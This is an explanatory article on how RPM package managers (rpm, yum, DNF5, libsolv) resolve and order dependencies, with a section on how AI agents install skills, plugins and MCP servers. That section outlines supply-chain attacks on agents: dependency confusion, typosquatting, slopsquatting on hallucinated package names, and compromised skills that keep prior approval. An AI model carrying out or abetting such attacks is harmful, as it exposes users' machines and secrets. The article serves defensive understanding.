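# Dependency resolution in RPM package managers and dependency confusion in the skills, plugins and tools of AI agents

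## Packages, dependencies and the extensions that AI agents install

A package manager is a program that installs, updates and removes other software, which comes in packages. Each package is a bundle of files with metadata, a machine-readable description of the package's name, its version and what it needs to run. Linux distributions, the operating systems that companies and volunteers build around the Linux kernel, supply most of their software as packages. One family of distributions, including Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, uses the RPM package format, and its users install software with the package managers yum and DNF.

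AI agents now have a similar but newer and looser arrangement. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as reading files and running commands. Users extend it with skills, plugins and tool servers that other people have written. These extensions depend on other software, which their authors often don't declare.

### Four packages

Suppose that a company prepares its bills with a program named `invoice-maker`, and that a single collection of packages holds everything the program needs.

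| Package | What it requires | What it provides besides its own name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `invoice-maker` 3.0 | `page-writer`, version 2.0 or later; `mail-service` | nothing |
| `page-writer` 2.1 | `glyph-set` | nothing |
| `glyph-set` 1.4 | nothing | nothing |
| `post-runner` 5.2 | nothing | `mail-service` |

A dependency is anything a package needs to work, so `page-writer` is a dependency of `invoice-maker`. `glyph-set` is a transitive dependency of `invoice-maker` because only `page-writer` requires it directly. A user who installs `invoice-maker` may never learn that `glyph-set` exists.

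`mail-service` is a provided name (RPM documents use the word "capability"), not the name of a package. `post-runner` meets the requirement by declaring that it can supply `mail-service`. RPM's *Dependencies*, part of the rpm project's documentation, gives the example of a mail program that needs a local delivery agent, but not a particular one. A package can meet that requirement by having the required name or by declaring it. This is convenient, but a requirement of this kind specifies the name to match, not who should have made the package.

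The four packages are in a repository, which is a collection of packages together with its index. A Linux distribution or a third party runs the repository and decides what goes in. A registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, is more open because anyone can publish a package under a name that isn't already taken.

The resolver is the part of a package manager that reads the index and picks a set of packages that satisfies every dependency. When asked to install `invoice-maker`, it picks all four packages.

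### What rpm does and what yum and DNF add

Erik Troan and Marc Ewing wrote rpm at Red Hat in 1995, and it still installs the packages on these systems. The user has to know where each package is and give rpm either the file or a web address. If given an address, rpm downloads the package before installing it, according to Arch Linux's *RPM(8)*, a copy of the program's manual page from March 2026.

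Given package files, rpm checks that a package already installed or in the same batch meets each requirement. It also checks for declared conflicts, orders the packages by their dependencies, and runs their scriptlets, which are small programs that a package can execute while rpm installs or removes it. System-wide installation normally needs administrator rights, so scriptlets normally run with those rights too. The rpm manual page that Arch Linux publishes includes a command for displaying a package's scriptlets, with the advice that anyone about to install an unknown package should "at least do this!"

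A user who gives rpm only the file for `invoice-maker` gets an error listing `page-writer` and `mail-service` as missing. After finding `page-writer`, the user discovers that `glyph-set` is missing too. With a few dozen packages, this becomes what Linux users call "dependency hell".

Yum automated the search for packages and their dependencies. Seth Vidal and Michael Stenner developed it from 2002 to maintain the Red Hat Linux machines of Duke University's physics department. They based it on an older updater for the Yellow Dog distribution, and its name stands for Yellowdog Updater, Modified. According to Red Hat (2022), a front end like Yum looks for a package in one or more remote repositories and reports an error if it can't find it. It also collects the package's dependencies and passes the files to rpm. Packagers can mark a dependency as recommended or suggested, but according to RPM,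 rpm itself ignores these marks and leaves them to dependency solvers.

DNF began as a fork of yum, and Fedora offered it for testing in 2013. According to the DNF Team, the project began because yum had an undocumented programming interface, a broken dependency-solving algorithm, and internal functions that its developers could not change without crashing the plugins that called them. Yum also depended on Python 2 while Fedora was moving to Python 3. *DNF replacing yum* (Willis, 2015) reports that Fedora's engineering committee settled on the switch in June 2014. DNF became the default with Fedora 22 in May 2015, and the `yum` command remained as a script that redirects to DNF. Red Hat Enterprise Linux followed in 2019. *Package Management System* (McKee, Urpelainen and Cotton) gives Fedora 41 as the release in which DNF became the default, but that release fits the switch to DNF5, a later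 rewrite.

### What agents install

An agent that can run commands can install software through rpm's front ends or the installers for npm and PyPI. On a programmer's own machine, it ordinarily acts with that programmer's permissions, unless the program around the model asks for approval or confines it to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. Extensions can also bring in software that someone else chose.

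A skill is a folder built around a text file, SKILL.md, that tells an agent in ordinary language how to do a task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard two months later. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), several dozen agent products have since adopted it. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires every skill to have a name and a description, but the format has no field for dependencies. The optional "compatibility" field holds up to 500 characters of free text, where an author may write that the skill needs Git, Docker and an internet connection. A person or a language model can read that sentence, but a dependency resolver cannot use it.

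Skills can still cause packages to be installed. Their instructions can tell the agent to run a command that downloads a package and immediately executes it. The Agent Skills guide to scripts covers this practice and advises pinning the version, which means fixing the dependency to one stated release. Scripts in a skill's folder can also list packages. Li and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which the Python tool uv installed a script's unpinned dependencies when the script ran, without notifying the user.

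A skill's scripts have different rights depending on the program that hosts the agent. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code can now isolate files and network access, but users have to turn this on. The model receives only what a script prints, not a record of what else the script did.

A plugin is an installable extension of an agent program. According to Anthropic, Claude Code plugins can include skills, additional agents, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. A plugin can also name other plugins as dependencies, and Claude Code then installs those too. Anthropic says missing dependencies may be installed during automatic updates or when plugins are reloaded, which can be well after the user chose to install the plugin.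 Kapner (2026) writes in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, on Red Hat's developer site, that installing a plugin gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. Kapner also finds no central vetting, code signing or sandboxing in the marketplace. Li and colleagues mention optional isolation, but it reduces the sandboxing problem only for users who turn it on.

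An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that Anthropic published in November 2024. Some servers run on their provider's machines with the provider's rights and install nothing on the user's machine. A local server is ordinary software that runs with the user's rights, so installing it also means installing the packages it needs. People typically install local servers straight from source repositories, and the protocol's distribution model requires no review.

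A marketplace is a site or index from which agents or their users install skills and plugins. It falls somewhere between a distribution's repository and a public registry. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, hosting one requires only a Git repository or web address with a correctly formatted index file. The host may be a company that reviews every plugin or a stranger who reviews none. The large community marketplaces for skills hold hundreds of thousands of entries and, as Li and colleagues found, require no security review. A marketplace is only a catalogue and does not itself run on the user's machine, but a change to the catalogue can reach that machine through an update.

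### Faults in the graph and faults of identity

Packages and their requirements form a graph in which each package points to what it needs. Some failures are defects in this graph. If the repository no longer has `glyph-set`, or has only a version that `page-writer` cannot use, the request for `invoice-maker` has an unresolved dependency, because no available and compatible package meets it. If a new release of `glyph-set` starts to require `page-writer`, the two form a circular dependency, a chain that leads back to its starting point. Even if both packages are present and intact, it is not obvious which one rpm should install first.

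A fault of identity leaves the dependency graph intact. Every requirement has a match and the versions agree, so the resolver reports success, but the package accepted under the name `glyph-set` comes from someone whom neither the user nor the author of `page-writer` meant to trust.

In practice, the difference is mostly that users are more likely to notice an unresolved dependency than a malicious package. An unresolved dependency usually produces an error message and the software isn't installed, whereas a malicious package may do everything the genuine one does, plus something else. However, Willis reports that DNF, at the time of the 2015 switch from yum, silently left out updates with broken dependencies. One participant in the Fedora debate objected that yum's complaints were a main way for packagers to learn of their mistakes. A package manager has to be designed to hide dependency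 errors, but a malicious package that works like the genuine one causes no error in the first place.

Claude Code's plugin system has separate rules for the versions and the sources of dependencies. If a plugin requires a version range of another plugin that has its own repository, and no release falls within that range, the installation fails. A dependency given by its bare name resolves in the marketplace of the plugin that declares it, so a plugin of the same name elsewhere cannot take its place. An author may name another marketplace, but by default Claude Code will not install the dependency from there unless the user already has it installed and enabled. Anthropic says this is to stop one marketplace from silently installing plugins from "a source the user hasn't reviewed". Solving version constraints cannot provide this protection, because it does not establish which source a plugin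 should come from. The rule covers plugins that depend on other plugins, but not the packages that a plugin's scripts download from npm or PyPI.

### Four ways to get the wrong `glyph-set`

Malicious dependencies arrive by different routes, and a defence against one route can be useless against another. Suppose the company writes `glyph-set` in Python, keeps it on a private server, and lets its machines install from both that server and PyPI.

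In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package on PyPI that is also named `glyph-set`. An installer that consults both servers and identifies packages only by name may choose the attacker's package. The attack requires neither a misspelled name nor a break-in to the private server. The installer lacks a rule that ties the name to its source, like the one Claude Code applies to bare plugin names.

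Suppose instead that `glyph-set` is a well-known public package. Typosquatting means publishing a malicious package under a similar name, such as `glyphset`, and waiting for someone to type or choose it by mistake. A rule tying names to sources does not prevent this, because the request itself contains the wrong name. Someone has to compare that name with the intended one or verify the publisher. Li and colleagues note that neither users nor agents verify a skill's publisher cryptographically before choosing it. Agents also select skills by matching a request against the description written by the skill's author, so a malicious skill can be selected without imitating any name.

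Language models can invent package names. Asked for a script that handles fonts, a model may include an instruction to install `glyph-set-helpers`, a plausible name for a package that does not exist. At first, the dependency cannot be resolved and the script fails with an error. An attacker can then register the name, which is known as slopsquatting, and the unchanged script will install the attacker's package the next time it runs. The missing dependency has then become a problem of package identity. It is useful to check whether the package existed before the model named it and who published it, because there is no genuine package whose name could be compared.

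These checks all fail when an attacker compromises a genuine package. If an attacker takes over the `glyph-set` maintainers' account and publishes a new version, the name and source are still right, and existing users receive the change as a routine update. A pin that records the exact content, usually through a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the files change), protects users who pinned a clean version, but it would also keep a malicious version in place. Skills are vulnerable to this kind of attack because, as Li and colleagues point out, approval attaches to a skill's identity and not to a version of its content. A skill that changes after installation therefore keeps the approval its user gave to the earlier text.

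RPM developers have worked on faults in the dependency graph for about three decades, mainly using metadata that lists what each package needs and resolvers that act on it. A good deal of that experience arguably applies to faults of identity in what agents install, because nobody can check the source of an unlisted dependency, and skills currently have no standard place to list theirs. But a resolver does not check whether a declared name refers to the intended package, and each requirement it satisfies automatically adds a package, and often a publisher, that the user did not choose.

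## How yum and DNF choose packages, and what happens when they cannot

The request for `invoice-maker` was easy to resolve because each requirement had exactly one provider. Most machines have several repositories enabled, with more than one version of the same package on offer. Different packages declare the same provided name, and some packages cannot be installed together. The resolver has to choose between candidates, and a choice that satisfies one requirement can make a later one impossible to meet.

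### Yum's step-by-step search

Yum resolved dependencies one package at a time. Starting with the requested package, it searched the index for packages that met each requirement, chose one using a set of scoring rules, and added that package to the transaction, the batch of changes that rpm carries out together. It then did the same for each added package's requirements until all were met.

When yum chose between two providers of a dependency, its choice could turn out, a few rounds later, to need something that conflicted with an installed package. Yum had no general way to go back and try the other provider, so it could report an error for a request that had a solution.

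A resolver is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Mancinelli, Boender and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Managing the Complexity of Large Free and Open Source Package-Based Software Distributions* that many package managers of the mid-2000s were incomplete. These package managers relied on rules of thumb and sometimes reported a package as broken when a user could install it. The paper discusses Debian's apt, Mandriva's urpmi and a tool named Smart, but not yum. Smart aimed for completeness, but the researchers found it unacceptably slow for checking whether a distribution's packages were installable.

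Michael Schroeder is a developer at SUSE, which makes another family of RPM-based distributions. By Schroeder's account in the history page of libsolv, SUSE's own solver was first built to update existing systems, and it became fragile when SUSE used it for complete installations and added support for optional dependencies. In 2007 Schroeder looked for a better algorithm in yum, apt and Smart and found none convincing. During a company hack week that June, Schroeder came across a note about applying SAT algorithms to Debian packages. By the end of the week, a new solver based on ideas from the small open-source program minisat had produced its first correct answers. In January 2008 SUSE decided to switch to it. The code became the library libsolv, which DNF's developers used in place of yum's resolver.

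### Dependencies as true-or-false rules

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. To turn package selection into this problem, the solver creates a variable for each available version of every package. The variable is true if that version will be on the machine after the transaction and false if it will not.

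Each dependency then becomes a rule, a list of statements of which at least one must hold. The solver needs an assignment that satisfies all the rules together. openSUSE's *Libzypp satsolver basics* and openSUSE's *How the SAT solver works*, documentation from the community distribution that SUSE sponsors, give these translations:

| Situation | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| A requires a name that B1, B2 and B3 provide | not A, or B1, or B2, or B3 |
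| A conflicts with a name that B1 and B2 provide | not A, or not B1; and, as a second rule, not A, or not B2 |
| A obsoletes B1 | not A, or not B1 |
| The user asks to install A | A |
| The user asks to remove A | not A |
| A requires a name that nothing provides | not A |
| A is on the machine, and A2 and A3 are acceptable updates | A, or A2, or A3 |

The rule for Requires is that either A is not installed or at least one provider is. A conflict needs a separate rule for each provider, because A cannot be installed alongside any of them. Obsoletes declares that one package replaces another, often after a change of name. The solver treats it as a conflict, so that the old and new packages are never installed together, and also accepts the new package as an update of the old one.

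Two versions of the same package normally cannot be installed together either. DNF makes an exception for a short list of packages, mainly kernels, and keeps up to three versions of each so that a user can start the machine with an older kernel.

Mancinelli and colleagues define the goal of dependency resolution independently of any solver. An installation is a set of packages. It is healthy if every requirement of every package in it has at least one provider in the set (abundance) and no two packages in it conflict (peace). A package is installable if at least one healthy installation contains it.

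The translation drops the provided names. `invoice-maker` requires `mail-service`, but the rule lists only the packages that provide this name, `post-runner` and any others, and any one of them satisfies it.

### Forced moves, free choices and learned rules

The solver starts with unit propagation: if all but one of the statements in a rule are false, the last must be true. In a Requires rule, if A must be on the machine and B3 is the only provider still possible, the solver adds B3. If no provider is possible, it rules out A. Each new fact may settle other rules, so the solver repeats the step until it can deduce nothing more.

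Some rules may still be open at that point, usually because a requirement has two or more possible providers. The solver then makes an educated guess. According to openSUSE, it first tries to keep the packages already installed, then takes the best remaining provider for each requirement still open. Once every rule holds, it marks all undecided packages as false so that the transaction doesn't install anything unnecessary.

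A guess may lead to a contradiction. openSUSE's example amounts to a package `a` that requires both `b` and `c`, which conflict. If the solver guesses that `a` is true, then `b` and `c` must both be true, but `b` makes `c` false. The solver derives a new rule, "not `a`", from the rules involved and keeps it for the rest of the search. It then undoes its last free choice and continues. This technique, first used in the 1996 solver GRASP, is the main advantage over yum's search. A bad guess slows the solver a little, whereas it could make yum's whole request fail. If a contradiction arises with no free choice left to undo, the request has no solution.

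The package manager also has its own rules, called system policies, for what the solver may do to installed packages. In SUSE's version, the solver must not remove them, downgrade them, or replace them with a build for another processor type or from another vendor. The people who write and configure the package manager choose these policies, and they differ between distributions. By default, DNF5 lets the solver downgrade a dependency and change its vendor.

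### The libx example

Suppose a user asks DNF for `app`, which requires `libx`. The base repository has libx 1.4 and a second repository has libx 2.0, and the machine can hold only one of them. It already has a package named `tool`, which conflicts with libx 2.0. The solver works with five rules:

1. `app` (the user's request)
2. not `app`, or libx 1.4, or libx 2.0 (`app` requires `libx`)
3. not libx 1.4, or not libx 2.0 (one version at a time)
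4. not `tool`, or not libx 2.0 (the conflict)
5. `tool` (the package stays on the machine)

Rules 1 and 5 make `app` and `tool` true. With `tool` true, rule 4 makes libx 2.0 false. Rule 2 can then hold only if libx 1.4 is true, and rule 3 holds as well. The solver has made no guesses, and DNF installs `app` with libx 1.4. DNF doesn't treat installing the older version as a failure. According to its configuration reference, DNF 4 guarantees the highest version only for packages that the user requests directly, not for their dependencies.

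Without `tool`, rules 4 and 5 disappear. `app` is still true, but rule 2 has two open statements and nothing forces either one, so the solver has to choose. If both repositories have default settings, it takes the newer version, libx 2.0, and rule 3 excludes 1.4. The user asked only for `app` and may have enabled the second repository months ago for another program, but that repository now supplies a library that the base repository also offers. Both versions satisfy every rule, because no rule restricts which repository `libx` comes from.

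Now put `tool` back and suppose that the base repository has dropped libx 1.4. Rule 2 shrinks to "not `app`, or libx 2.0", and rule 3 is no longer needed. Because `app` is true, libx 2.0 must be true. Because `tool` is true, libx 2.0 must be false. The solver made no free choice on the way, so it has nothing to undo, and the request is unsolvable. DNF changes nothing on the machine and prints an explanation close to this:

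```
Problem: problem with installed package
  - installed package tool-1.0 conflicts with libx = 2.0
    provided by libx-2.0 from second
  - package app-1.0 from base requires libx,
    but none of the providers can be installed
  - conflicting requests
```

These lines are the rules that led to the contradiction. openSUSE points out that such a set always includes at least one rule that the user can change. A machine with no packages has no conflicts, so the packages' metadata cannot produce a contradiction without a request or a policy. Here the user can give up `app` (rule 1) or allow DNF to remove `tool` (rule 5), but only the packagers can change rules 2 and 4.

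Allowing removals can be risky. openSUSE's *Libzypp satsolver* gives the solver's two basic laws as fulfilling the request and keeping the system consistent. The solver treats every package alike, so a single broken dependency can lead it to remove many packages. The remaining packages have both abundance (every dependency is met) and peace (no packages conflict), but the machine may be close to useless.

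Mancinelli and colleagues found a real contradiction of the same kind in Debian. The package `cacti-cactid` required `libsnmp5` at version 5.2.1.2 or later. The only suitable version in the repository conflicted with that release of `cacti-cactid` and all earlier ones, so nobody could install `cacti-cactid`.

### Hard in theory, quick in practice

Mandriva's 2006 distribution had 4,211 packages in its main section. Each can be installed or not, which gives 2 to the power of 4,211 combinations. That number has 1,268 digits, so no program can try them all.

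Deciding whether a package is installable is also NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but the problem is as hard as any other whose answers are quick to check. A program can check a proposed set of packages by looking for missing requirements and conflicts. The proof that the problem is this hard turns an arbitrary SAT formula into a repository, the reverse of what libsolv does.

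The formula "(x or not y) and (y or z)" can be written as a set of packages. Each variable becomes two packages that conflict, such as `x-true` and `x-false`. Both `x-true` and `y-false` provide the name `first-part`, while `y-true` and `z-true` provide `second-part`. A package called `puzzle` requires both names. Installing `puzzle` solves the formula, because the chosen packages make both parts true without giving any variable two values. If the formula has no solution, `puzzle` can't be installed. The same construction works for a formula of any size, so a method that quickly resolved every repository would also quickly solve every SAT problem. Researchers proved this result for Debian's dependencies in 1999. The European research project EDOS, which funded the work by Mancinelli and colleagues, extended it to RPM in 2005.

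Dependency resolution is difficult because a requirement can have several providers and packages can conflict. The solver could follow the chain of requirements if each had only one provider, or install every provider if none conflicted. Multiple versions of a package create both problems, since libx 1.4 and 2.0 can each satisfy `app` but cannot be installed together.

Unlike in the `puzzle` example, most requirements in ordinary repositories have only one sensible provider, so unit propagation settles them without guessing. The solver can also ignore most of the repository. Mancinelli and colleagues show that whether a package can be installed depends only on its dependency closure, which is the package itself and all its possible direct and transitive dependencies.

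In their tests, a general-purpose SAT solver took less than a second on the hardest single package. A specialised program, rpmcheck, checked all the Mandriva packages in 8 seconds, and its Debian counterpart checked 34,701 packages in 43 seconds, both on a single-processor machine of the time. The researchers also tried constraint programming, but its running time tended to grow exponentially on large problems.

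Finding any valid set of packages is easier than finding the best one. *OPIUM*, a thesis from the University of California, San Diego, presents a package manager that finds a valid set whenever one exists and optimises an objective that the user provides, such as preferring smaller packages. Chris Tucker and colleagues published the work in 2007. They compared Opium with Debian's apt-get on 600 records of real installations and found that it was fast enough to use and that both guarantees brought concrete benefits. BUILDSI, a research project on software integration, notes that when Opium finds no solution it returns a proof tree, whose leaves are packages that the user could try removing. Libsolv also explains its failures, but it builds its preferences into the order in which it makes free choices, so its answer is always valid and usually sensible but not guaranteed to be the best.

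### When DNF finds no solution

The simplest failure is a requirement that no available package provides. Someone may have removed the needed package from the repository or misspelled its name in the metadata, or it may be in a repository that the user hasn't enabled. This was the most common fault in the distributions that Mancinelli and colleagues checked. In Mandriva, 42 of 4,211 packages could not be installed, and 38 of those lacked a dependency. In Debian, 123 packages could not be installed, and 111 of those lacked a dependency. Conflicts caused the other 16 failures across the two distributions. Conflicts are harder to find by hand because every required package is present and the problem appears only when someone tries to combine them.

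Repositories can also become incompatible when they update at different times. Suppose a third-party repository has a plugin that requires exactly libx 1.4, and the distribution then publishes libx 1.5. Until the third party rebuilds its plugin, no valid set of packages contains both the plugin and the new library. The repository index on the user's machine can also be out of date. By default, DNF5 waits 48 hours before checking for a new one, so it may try to download a file that the server has already deleted.

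A mismatch does not always cause an error. The Red Hat Bugzilla report *dnf5 does not set releasever_minor variable from system-release(releasever_minor) RPM provide*, filed by a user in September 2025, describes a fault on AlmaLinux 10, which is compatible with Red Hat Enterprise Linux. An installed package declared the machine's minor release, but DNF5 didn't pick this up. It replaced its own packages, built for release 10.0, with packages of the same version built for 10.1. The older DNF 4, on the same machine, could not find the installed build in its repositories. DNF5 solved its rules correctly but used the wrong set of repositories.

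When DNF5 finds a contradiction, it stops and reports the reason unless one of two settings is turned on. Both are off by default. According to DNF5's list of changes, they replace a single DNF 4 option, `strict`, which covered two different situations.

With `skip_broken`, DNF5 skips packages it cannot install and installs the rest. In the third version of the libx example, a user who asked for `app` and a text editor would get only the editor. This is useful to someone who wants most of a long list right away, but the command no longer guarantees that all the requested software is installed. A script that relies on an error to detect failure would continue without `app`.

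With `skip_unavailable`, DNF5 ignores requested packages that no enabled repository has. An administrator may want this when using one package list for several releases of a distribution, some of which lack certain packages. But DNF5 then no longer stops when a name is misspelled or the administrator has forgotten to enable a repository.

The third setting, `best`, is on by default in DNF5. It makes the solver use the highest available version or fail. Without it, DNF5 accepts an older version when the newest can't be installed, so an upgrade may leave a package unchanged. The machine keeps working, but it may miss a security fix, and the user may not notice that the repository has a fault.

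In DNF 4, `best` was off by default, though distributions could change it. According to DNF's comparison with yum, a plain `dnf update` behaved as yum was supposed to with its `--skip-broken` option. When DNF replaced yum, one participant in the Fedora debate objected to it silently skipping updates. DNF5's developers turned `best` on so that important updates would not be skipped and faults in a distribution would be found earlier.

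A related setting, `skip_if_unavailable`, lets DNF5 continue when it cannot reach a repository. It is off by default, although a distribution can turn it on. Suppose the machine has no `tool` and `app` comes from a third repository. If the base repository went down with the setting on, the second repository would be the only source of `libx`, and DNF5 would install libx 2.0 even if the user had configured it to prefer the base repository.

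### Settings that decide between valid candidates

Often there are several valid answers, as in the libx example without `tool`. DNF5's configuration reference gives the settings that then matter most:

| Setting | Default in DNF5 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `priority` | 99 | The repository with the lowest value wins, even if its version is older |
| `cost` | 1000 | Between repositories of equal priority, the lowest value wins |
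| `best` | on | The solver uses the highest available version or fails |
| `allow_vendor_change` | on | An upgrade may replace a package with one from another vendor |
| `install_weak_deps` | on | A new package also brings in the packages that its metadata recommends |

A lower priority number means a stronger preference. If the administrator gives the base repository a priority of 50 and leaves the second at 99, `app` gets libx 1.4. If both have the same priority, it gets 2.0. The cost setting is mainly for convenience, such as making DNF5 use a copy on the local disk before a remote one.

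Of these settings, priority comes closest to expressing trust, but it applies to whole repositories. An administrator who gives the base repository priority for the sake of `libx` also prefers it for every other package that both repositories hold, including any that the second repository maintains better. If every repository keeps the default priority of 99, none is preferred over another. A repository enabled for one small program can then supply any package on the system by offering a higher version number.

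DNF5 can tie package names to sources. The `includepkgs` option limits a repository to the packages on a list, and `excludepkgs` hides particular packages. An administrator could enable the second repository for a single program and hide that repository's `libx`. But these lists are empty by default, and unless somebody fills them in, any enabled repository may meet an RPM requirement. Claude Code, by contrast, ties bare plugin names to one marketplace by default.

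The command-line option `--from-repo` only partly controls where packages come from. DNF5 takes the packages that the user names from the chosen repository, but it may take their dependencies from any enabled one. A user who asks for `app` with `--from-repo=base` can still receive libx 2.0, a library they may never have heard of, from the second repository.

Signatures only show that a package comes from the holder of a key the machine accepts. If the administrator has accepted the keys of both repositories, both versions of `libx` can pass the signature check.

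### The vendor rule and Fedora's two attempts to introduce it

An RPM package can carry a vendor tag, a short text naming the organisation or person behind the build. The `allow_vendor_change` setting determines whether DNF5 may replace a package with one that has a different vendor tag. Fedora users have had trouble with the setting both on and off.

In 2023, while DNF5 was still in development, its developers turned vendor changes off by default. That July a user tried to upgrade glibc, the C library that most Linux programs need, to a newer build from Copr, a Fedora service where people build packages and publish them in their own repositories. DNF5 reported that it had nothing to do and gave no reason. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *dnf5 should warn when 'allow_vendor_change=false' ignores copr packages etc* (2023), the user Petr Menšík accepted that this was a feature but asked for a warning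 that included a term to search for. Another user could not install packages built on their own machine and saw only the message "conflicting requests". Red Hat Bugzilla's *dnf5 fails to install locally built RPMs due to "conflicting requests"* (2023) records that the developers had reversed the default by 25 July.

In the summer of 2026, Jaroslav Rohel, a DNF developer at Red Hat, began the second attempt by proposing to turn off vendor changes throughout Fedora. The Fedora Project's *Disable Vendor Change by Default* (2026) argues that an update can break a working system by silently overwriting or downgrading a graphics driver or multimedia package with another vendor's build. Under the proposal, DNF5 keeps the existing package and tells the user about the conflict. Users can switch vendors for particular packages with the `--from-vendor` option, and administrators can write rules that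 treat certain vendors as equivalent. Packages that users install directly from a file are exempt, which removes the cause of the second complaint in 2023.

The drawback is that users can get stuck on an older version of a package. In the Fedora Project's discussion of the proposal, one user asked what would happen if someone installed a package from Copr and Fedora later published a newer version. Rohel confirmed that the machine would keep the Copr package, because the proposal aimed to prevent unrequested changes of vendor. In the ticket for the vote by Fedora's engineering committee (amoloney, 2026), one member wrote that many people would find this surprising, because they often use Copr only to test something, and suggested an exemption. Another member replied that an exemption would break Fedora Asahi Remix, a version of Fedora for Apple computers, which has locked packages to their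 vendors from the beginning. Rohel has shown a rule that might satisfy both sides by letting a package move from Copr to Fedora when Fedora has a higher version, but never back.

The committee approved the change for Fedora 45 on 21 July 2026, but the new configuration reached only Rawhide, Fedora's development branch, before the August deadlines. In Gompa's *Ship sticky vendor feature configuration* (2026), Adam Williamson of Fedora called it "a potentially very disruptive Change" and advised against adding it so late. According to Moloney's tracking bug (2026), the committee voted five to two on 10 September to move the change to Fedora 46. The Fedora Project (2026) released Fedora 45 without it on 4 November, so DNF5 may still change a package's vendor during an upgrade on the current release.

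Even with the rule in force, the vendor tag is weak evidence of origin. Anyone who builds a package can write any vendor name in it, so the rule protects better against accidental switches than against deliberate imitation. According to the manual page for DNF5's vendor policy files, DNF5 compares vendors when it replaces a package, in an upgrade, downgrade or reinstallation, so the rule does not cover a dependency installed for the first time. In the libx example without `tool`, the machine has no `libx` yet, so DNF5 would install version 2.0 from the second repository whether or not it allowed vendor changes.

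## Circular dependencies in RPM and the order of installation

The solver outputs an unordered set of packages. rpm installs packages one at a time, so after DNF passes it the set, rpm puts each package after the ones it requires. If packages require each other in a circle, the solver can still select them, but no installation order meets this condition for all of them.

### Two packages that require each other

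Suppose a new release of `glyph-set` includes a preview tool that needs `page-writer`, while `page-writer` still needs `glyph-set`. When a user asks for `page-writer`, DNF adds `glyph-set` because `page-writer` requires it. Since `page-writer` already meets the requirement of `glyph-set`, DNF selects both without guessing.

rpm has two possible sequences. If it installs `page-writer` first, `glyph-set` is missing at that moment, and the other way round `page-writer` is missing. Either way, the machine ends up with both packages and every requirement met. The gap lasts only from one installation to the next, and it matters only if something has to run in that time.

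openSUSE had a real pair of this kind in 2024. `libncurses6`, a library for drawing text interfaces in a terminal, required `terminfo-base`, which describes the different types of terminal. `terminfo-base` in turn required `ncurses`. No package has that name, so one developer at first saw no loop, but `ncurses` is a provided name and `libncurses6` declares it. Zhao (2024), in *Cyclic dependencies between RPM packages*, asked on a mailing list whether openSUSE should do anything about such cycles. Another participant pointed out that `terminfo-base` has no scriptlets that use the library, and that the library package only puts files on the disk, so either order works.

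Robert Webb suggested that `terminfo-base` only needed to rule out older versions of the library. A Conflicts declaration could do that without creating a loop, because rpm ignores conflicts when it orders packages. The package's maintainers instead weakened the requirement to a recommendation. Users could then install `terminfo-base` alone, but the loop remains when it and the library are in the same transaction, because rpm then also orders packages by their recommendations, according to the *Package ordering* chapter of the rpm manual.

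### How rpm orders packages

rpm uses a topological sort, a method of arranging items so that none comes before something it needs. For each package, rpm counts the requirements that other packages in the transaction meet. In the original `invoice-maker` example, which has no loop, the count is two for `invoice-maker`, one for `page-writer`, and zero for `glyph-set` and `post-runner`. rpm takes a package whose count is zero and subtracts one from the count of every package that requires it. Once `glyph-set` and `post-runner` are in the sequence, `page-writer` drops to zero, and then `invoice-maker` does. When rpm removes software, it reverses the direction.

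The counts inside a loop never reach zero, so the sort would stop. rpm therefore looks first for groups in which every package requires every other, directly or through a chain. Such a group is a strongly connected component in computer science, and rpm's diagnostic output uses the same term. rpm sorts each group as a single item and installs its members consecutively once everything the group needs from outside is in place. According to RPM, "there is no such thing as a correct order for a loop", so within the group rpm has to ignore at least one requirement, which developers call cutting the loop.

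Packagers can influence the cut by adding a qualifier to a requirement:

| Form | When the package needs the dependency | Effect on installation order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Requires` | In use | Dependency first, but rpm may cut it in a loop |
| `Requires(pre)`, `Requires(post)` | In a scriptlet that runs just before or after rpm installs the package's files | Dependency first, and rpm tries to keep this order in a loop |
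| `Requires(preun)`, `Requires(postun)` | In a scriptlet that runs at removal | Can resolve a loop during installation |
| `Requires(meta)` | On the machine, at no particular moment | None |

According to Matilainen, a long-standing rpm developer, rpm always tries to install dependencies first, and `Requires(pre)` and `Requires(post)` differ from a plain `Requires` only in a dependency loop. Fedora developer Stephen Gallagher had assumed in 2018 that a plain `Requires` did not affect installation order, which Matilainen called a major misunderstanding.

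According to the copy of rpm's source code hosted by CentOS, rpm chooses where to cut a loop by first finding the packages whose scriptlets need another member of the loop. It gives these packages a distance of zero, the packages they require a distance of one, the next packages along the chain a distance of two, and so on. rpm starts with the package at the greatest distance and ignores its unmet requirements. This puts the cut as far as possible from the requirements that matter during installation.

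Suppose a scriptlet in `page-writer` runs a program from `glyph-set`, and the packager has declared this with `Requires(post)`. `glyph-set` has a plain requirement for `font-index`, which has a plain requirement for `page-writer`. The distances are zero for `page-writer`, one for `glyph-set` and two for `font-index`. rpm ignores the requirement of `font-index` for `page-writer` and installs `font-index` first, then `glyph-set`, then `page-writer`, so everything the scriptlet uses is on the machine when it runs.

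If `font-index` has a scriptlet that needs `page-writer`, the distance of `font-index` falls to zero, which leaves `glyph-set` the farthest at one. rpm therefore installs `glyph-set` first, without `font-index`, and then installs `page-writer`. `glyph-set` is now present, as the scriptlet of `page-writer` requires, but it cannot run without `font-index`, so the scriptlet fails. rpm followed both scriptlet requirements as written, but the qualifier protects only the direct requirement, not whatever the required package needs in turn.

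### Why a wrong order becomes a failure

If the packages in a loop only deliver files, they can be installed in any order with the same result. In *Circular dependencies in RPM*, Mabe (2014) counted 47 loops among about 1,500 packages on a Fedora 20 desktop. He was concerned about the loops whose members have scriptlets.

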